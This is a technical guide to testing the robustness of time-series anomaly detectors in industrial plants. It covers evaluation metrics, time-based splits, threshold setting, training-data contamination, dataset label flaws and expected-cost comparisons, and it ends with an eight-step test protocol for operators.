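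Calculating VUS-PR for 32 detectors on 870 series took 7 hours and 38 minutes. At that rate, scoring a robustness test with twelve conditions would take almost four days. Sylligardos and colleagues published an exact method that is 76 times faster on average, which would cut the scoring time to a little over an hour.

A 2026 review, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, finds that no evaluation standard is universally accepted. The 2026 robustness studies use different measures, so their results cannot be put into a single ranking. Ozbek and colleagues use plain F1 and the false-negative rate, Zhevnenko and colleagues use F1 for windows, Donné and colleagues use AUPRC, and Park, Han and colleagues use VUS-PR.

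A plant needs at least two measures, because VUS-PR and AUPRC cannot reveal a misplaced threshold. The share of attacks caught and the number of false alarms a day, measured at the threshold the plant will use, show the combined effect of worse anomaly scores and a misplaced threshold. Delay needs a separate figure, because most measures handle it poorly, as *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) points out.

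### Splitting the data

A deployed detector is trained on past data and then receives new data. A test can imitate this by splitting a recording by time rather than at random, because a random split puts near-copies of the test rows in the training set.

In the SWaT contamination experiment, only the LSTM autoencoder used a time-based split. It was also scored on windows of 30 rows, where a window counts as an attack if any row in it is an attack. Its F1 is therefore not strictly comparable with the other detectors' scores.

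Random splits can be even more misleading when the data contains times or serial numbers. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) randomly split 1.2 million IoT network connections in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, and kept each connection's identifier, port numbers and timestamp as inputs. A random forest was 99.98% accurate. After they shifted the inputs by 0.01 standard deviations, in directions meant to mislead a classifier, its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points. A convolutional network was still 95.5% accurate.

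Raj and colleagues blame the sharp boundaries that decision trees draw. Leakage from the timestamps and identifiers may also have contributed. Researchers usually run each attack at a set time, so a tree could learn to label everything between 14:00 and 14:20 as a port scan. It would still score well on a random split, which puts connections from the same attack in both the training and test sets. If the timestamps were spread evenly over one day, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would be about four minutes, enough to move some connections out of their time slot. Retraining without the timestamps and identifiers, on data split by time, would test this explanation.

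Splitting the data by time has a drawback for supervised classifiers. If each kind of attack occurs only once in the recording, some kinds will be missing from the training data. The evaluation then requires recordings of the same kind of attack from different days. In any case, each attack should be entirely in one part of the data, with a gap between the parts.

### Validation data and thresholds

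Validating on clean data, as in the SWaT experiment, isolates the damage to the model. But Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that this may be optimistic, because whatever let attacks into a plant's training archive would probably affect its validation data too.

An unnoticed attack in the validation data can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses similar attacks, even though the model is undamaged. A good test runs each experiment twice, once with clean and once with contaminated validation data.

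Studies also differ in whether they reset the threshold after corruption, as Ozbek and colleagues did, or freeze it, as Zhevnenko and colleagues did. Freezing the threshold shows how the detector performs when a sensor fails, while resetting it shows how much performance the plant could recover afterwards. Reporting both results helps separate errors caused by a poorly placed threshold from a decline in the detector's ability to rank anomalies above normal data. The new threshold must come from validation data, because choosing the one with the best F1 on the test data uses labels that no plant would have.

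### How much corruption, and what kind?

A "10% contamination" experiment can mean several things. In the SWaT experiment, a 10% budget made up 9.1% of the final training set when attack rows were added to the clean data, but 10% when noise altered existing rows. The difference is larger at higher budgets. For example, adding as many attack rows as there are clean rows is a budget of 100% but a contamination ratio of 50%.

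Moving anomalies from the test data into the training data can also lower F1 even when the detector performs no worse, because F1 depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. Sehili and Zhang illustrate this with detectors that catch 99% of anomalies in datasets with 10,000 normal readings. If such a detector raises false alarms on 5% of normal readings, its F1 is 0.80 when the test data has 1,000 anomalous readings. If an experimenter moves half of those anomalies into the training data, F1 falls to 0.66 even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Experimenters should therefore test the models trained on clean and contaminated data on the same test set.

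Testing one strength of noise is not enough either, because the small effect of weak noise in the SWaT experiment does not show where performance starts to fail. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests each disturbance at three strengths, including the loss of 10%, 25% and 50% of channels and timing shifts of 2, 5 and 10 steps. A range like this can reveal a sudden collapse in performance.

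Simulated faults let an experimenter control a fault's strength and repeat the test. Recorded faults are more realistic, but a plant may have only a few, and nobody knows what the readings would have been without them. An engineer can combine the two by using the maintenance log to decide which faults to simulate, then checking whether the detector reacts to the recorded faults in a similar way.

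### Repeated runs

Results also vary by chance. Ozbek and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that determine how the software splits the data, selects the attack rows and starts training. The local outlier factor's clean F1 had a standard deviation of 0.021, so its average of 0.876 is indistinguishable from the LSTM autoencoder's 0.881. Drops in F1 of 0.4 or more are far too large to be due to chance.

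Reporting only the best run inflates the result. With a standard deviation of 0.021 across runs, the best of ten would typically be about 0.03 above the average. If a paper reports the best clean run and the average contaminated run, that 0.03 looks like damage from contamination.

Testing with more random seeds does not make up for a lack of variety in the data. A hundred seeds on SWaT would give a precise estimate of a detector's performance, but only for one small water plant and the same few dozen attacks.

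### Flaws in the datasets

Sehili and Zhang summarise four flaws that Wu and Keogh found in popular benchmarks. Some anomalies are so obvious that one line of code finds them, anomalies are unrealistically frequent, some labels are wrong, and many anomalies come at the end of a recording. Sehili and Zhang disagree that frequent anomalies are a flaw, because a reliable test needs many varied anomalies. Frequent anomalies distort a comparison of detectors less than they distort an estimate of how many alarms will be false.

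Wrong labels can limit the best possible score. In a widely used version of the Tennessee Eastman data, the first 159 of the 960 readings in each faulty test run are labelled as faulty even though the fault has not started, so even a perfect detector could not have a recall above about 83% on those runs. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022) removed these readings in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*. They also left out three faults, out of 20, that barely change the readings.

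SWaT's labels have problems too. Kim, Choi and colleagues found windows labelled as attacks that looked more like normal operation than like other attacks. They also note that the training data in two spacecraft datasets, SMAP and MSL, contains unlabelled anomalies, so a contamination test on either dataset would start with data that is already contaminated.

Curating the data helps, but can introduce bias. When Liu and Paparrizos turned multichannel recordings into single-channel series for TSB-AD, they chose series partly because at least one detector scored well on them. This removes uninformative channels, but may also remove real anomalies that are hard to detect.

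### Is a disturbed attack still an attack?

Researchers often test a detector against a capable attacker by altering an attack's data until the detector classifies it as normal. However, the alteration may also make the attack harmless. Perales Gómez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who closes a valve to cut off a district's water. If the altered attack leaves the valve fully open, the water keeps flowing, and the detector is correct not to raise an alarm.

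Their method tries to exclude such cases.

1. Train the detector, along with two "support models" of different types that only separate normal data from abnormal data. They used a random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.
2. Change each attack sample in small steps until the detector classifies it as normal, then stop.
3. Discard the altered sample if the support models also classify it as normal, since it is probably harmless.
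4. For each remaining sample, divide the size of the change by the size of the original sample. A higher typical value means a more robust detector.

On simulated Tennessee Eastman data, the support models rejected about 15% of the altered samples for a convolutional network and 10% for an LSTM. The median change needed was 1.11 times the original sample for the convolutional network and 0.60 times for the LSTM. Without step 3, both detectors appeared about twice as robust.

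That doubling is surprisingly large. Even if the discarded 15% had needed the biggest changes, removing them would only lower the median to the original 42nd percentile. The paper's formula defines robustness as an average, but the reported results are medians. If the unfiltered figures are averages, a few extreme values could explain the doubling.

The values are also hard to interpret as safety margins. The data is standardised, so replacing every reading with its training average would be a change of exactly 1. The typical change of 1.11 is larger, which suggests that the search finds a change that works but not the smallest one, and that a cleverer attacker might need a much smaller change.

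The support models classify data as normal or abnormal, but they don't measure whether the plant is safe. Their F1 scores, 0.78 and 0.84, were also lower than those of the detectors, which were 0.93 for the LSTM and 0.98 for the convolutional network. Where a plant has a simulator, running the altered attack through it would test safety more directly.

This filter suits changes to the attack itself, but not noise or a dead sensor, which affect only the recording while the attack continues in the plant. If a sensor fails during an attack and the detector misses the attack because the readings look normal, the test should count that as a miss.

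### Summarising robustness

The simplest summary of robustness is the absolute loss, which is the clean score minus the score after corruption. Relative loss divides this difference by the clean score. Both can make a poor detector look robust, because it has little performance to lose. In *Benchmarking Inductive Biases*, a simple linear model kept 101.3% of its score under noise, but its clean VUS-ROC was only 0.55. For comparison, random scores typically got 0.60 on that measure in Lyu's tests.

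A fairer measure is the loss as a share of the detector's advantage over a trivial rule. The table gives this share for four detectors on SWaT, based on their clean and worst F1 scores in the contamination experiment. The trivial rule is to flag every row, which would give an F1 score of 0.217.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Worst F1 | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
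| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.216 | 0.660 | 75% | 100% |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.565 | 0.302 | 35% | 46% |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.768 | 0.045 | 6% | 8% |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The local outlier factor had no useful performance left, even with a relative loss of only three quarters. The isolation forest had zero loss, but its F1 was low. Studies should therefore report the score itself alongside any measure of loss.

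The worst-case score is useful for safety, but it depends on how many conditions the experimenter tried. Ozbek and colleagues tried twelve, and another condition could have given a worse result. An average over several strengths can hide a sudden failure. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 at three noise levels has the same average as one that scores 0.6 at all three. *RAMSeS* (2026), a method for choosing detectors, combines the rankings from three kinds of disturbance into one, which also hides how far apart the detectors are. Plotting the score at every strength avoids these problems and takes little space.

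### How likely is contamination?

A detector that is better on clean data can still be the worse choice if the training data may be contaminated. On SWaT, the LSTM autoencoder had an F1 of 0.881 with clean training data and 0.439 in its worst condition. PCA had 0.813 and 0.768. If p is the probability that the training data is contaminated, and contamination always causes the worst loss, the expected scores are

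LSTM autoencoder: 0.881 − 0.442p

PCA: 0.813 − 0.045p

The LSTM autoencoder and PCA have the same expected F1 when p = 0.068/0.397, or about 17%. Below that the autoencoder's expected F1 is higher, and above it PCA's is. The same calculation gives the break-even point between PCA and each of the other detectors that clearly beat it on clean data.

| Detector compared with PCA | Probability of contamination above which PCA is better |
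|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 21% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 17% |
| Local outlier factor | 10% |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | 10% |
| Nearest neighbours | 6% |

A 17% chance of contamination is plausible. If a plant has a 1.5% chance each month of an unnoticed fault or intrusion, a year-long recording has about a 17% chance of containing at least one. Reported sensor faults were more common than that in the building data described earlier, though most would probably do less harm than the attacks in the SWaT experiment.

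The 17% break-even point is only an illustration because it depends on several assumptions. If contamination typically caused half of the worst loss for both detectors, the break-even point would double to 34%. The weaknesses of the SWaT experiment also affect this estimate, especially the different splits, the use of labelled attacks to set thresholds, and the way attack rows entered the LSTM autoencoder's training sequence.

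The detector with the highest expected F1 may not have the lowest expected cost, so an operator can also repeat the calculation with the estimated cost of missed attacks and false alarms in place of F1. With clean training data, the LSTM autoencoder missed 20% of attack windows and PCA missed 31% of attack rows. If a missed attack could be catastrophic, the operator might give these figures more weight than F1, or run both detectors.

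### A test protocol for operators

The following protocol needs recordings of normal operation and some examples of attacks or faults. If a plant has no recorded attacks or faults, a process engineer can create examples by adding dangerous changes to a copy of the normal data.

1. List the events the detector must catch, the longest acceptable delay for each, and the number of false alarms a day that staff can handle.
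2. Split the data by time into training, validation and test periods, with gaps between them. Keep each attack or fault within one period, and remove timestamps and identifiers from the inputs.
3. Score some trivial rules first: flagging everything, raising random alarms, and using an untrained network. Reject any detector that does not clearly beat them. Don't use point adjustment.
4. Add complete attacks or faults to the training data so that they make up, for example, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the final set. Test once on the same kinds of event and once on different kinds. Repeat with contaminated validation data.
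5. Using the cleanly trained detector, disturb the test data with the faults that are most common in the maintenance log, at three or more strengths. Include the loss of every sensor on one controller. Score the detector with its original threshold, then with one reset on validation data that has the same fault.
6. Run every condition at least five times, with different seeds and different contaminating events. Report the average and the spread, not the best run.
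7. For each condition, record the share of events caught, the delay, the false alarms per day, and either AUPRC or VUS-PR. Plot each of them against the strength of the corruption.
8. Estimate how likely each kind of corruption is at the plant, and choose the detector with the lowest expected cost among those whose worst result is still acceptable. Repeat the test after major changes to the process and before a retrained model goes into service.
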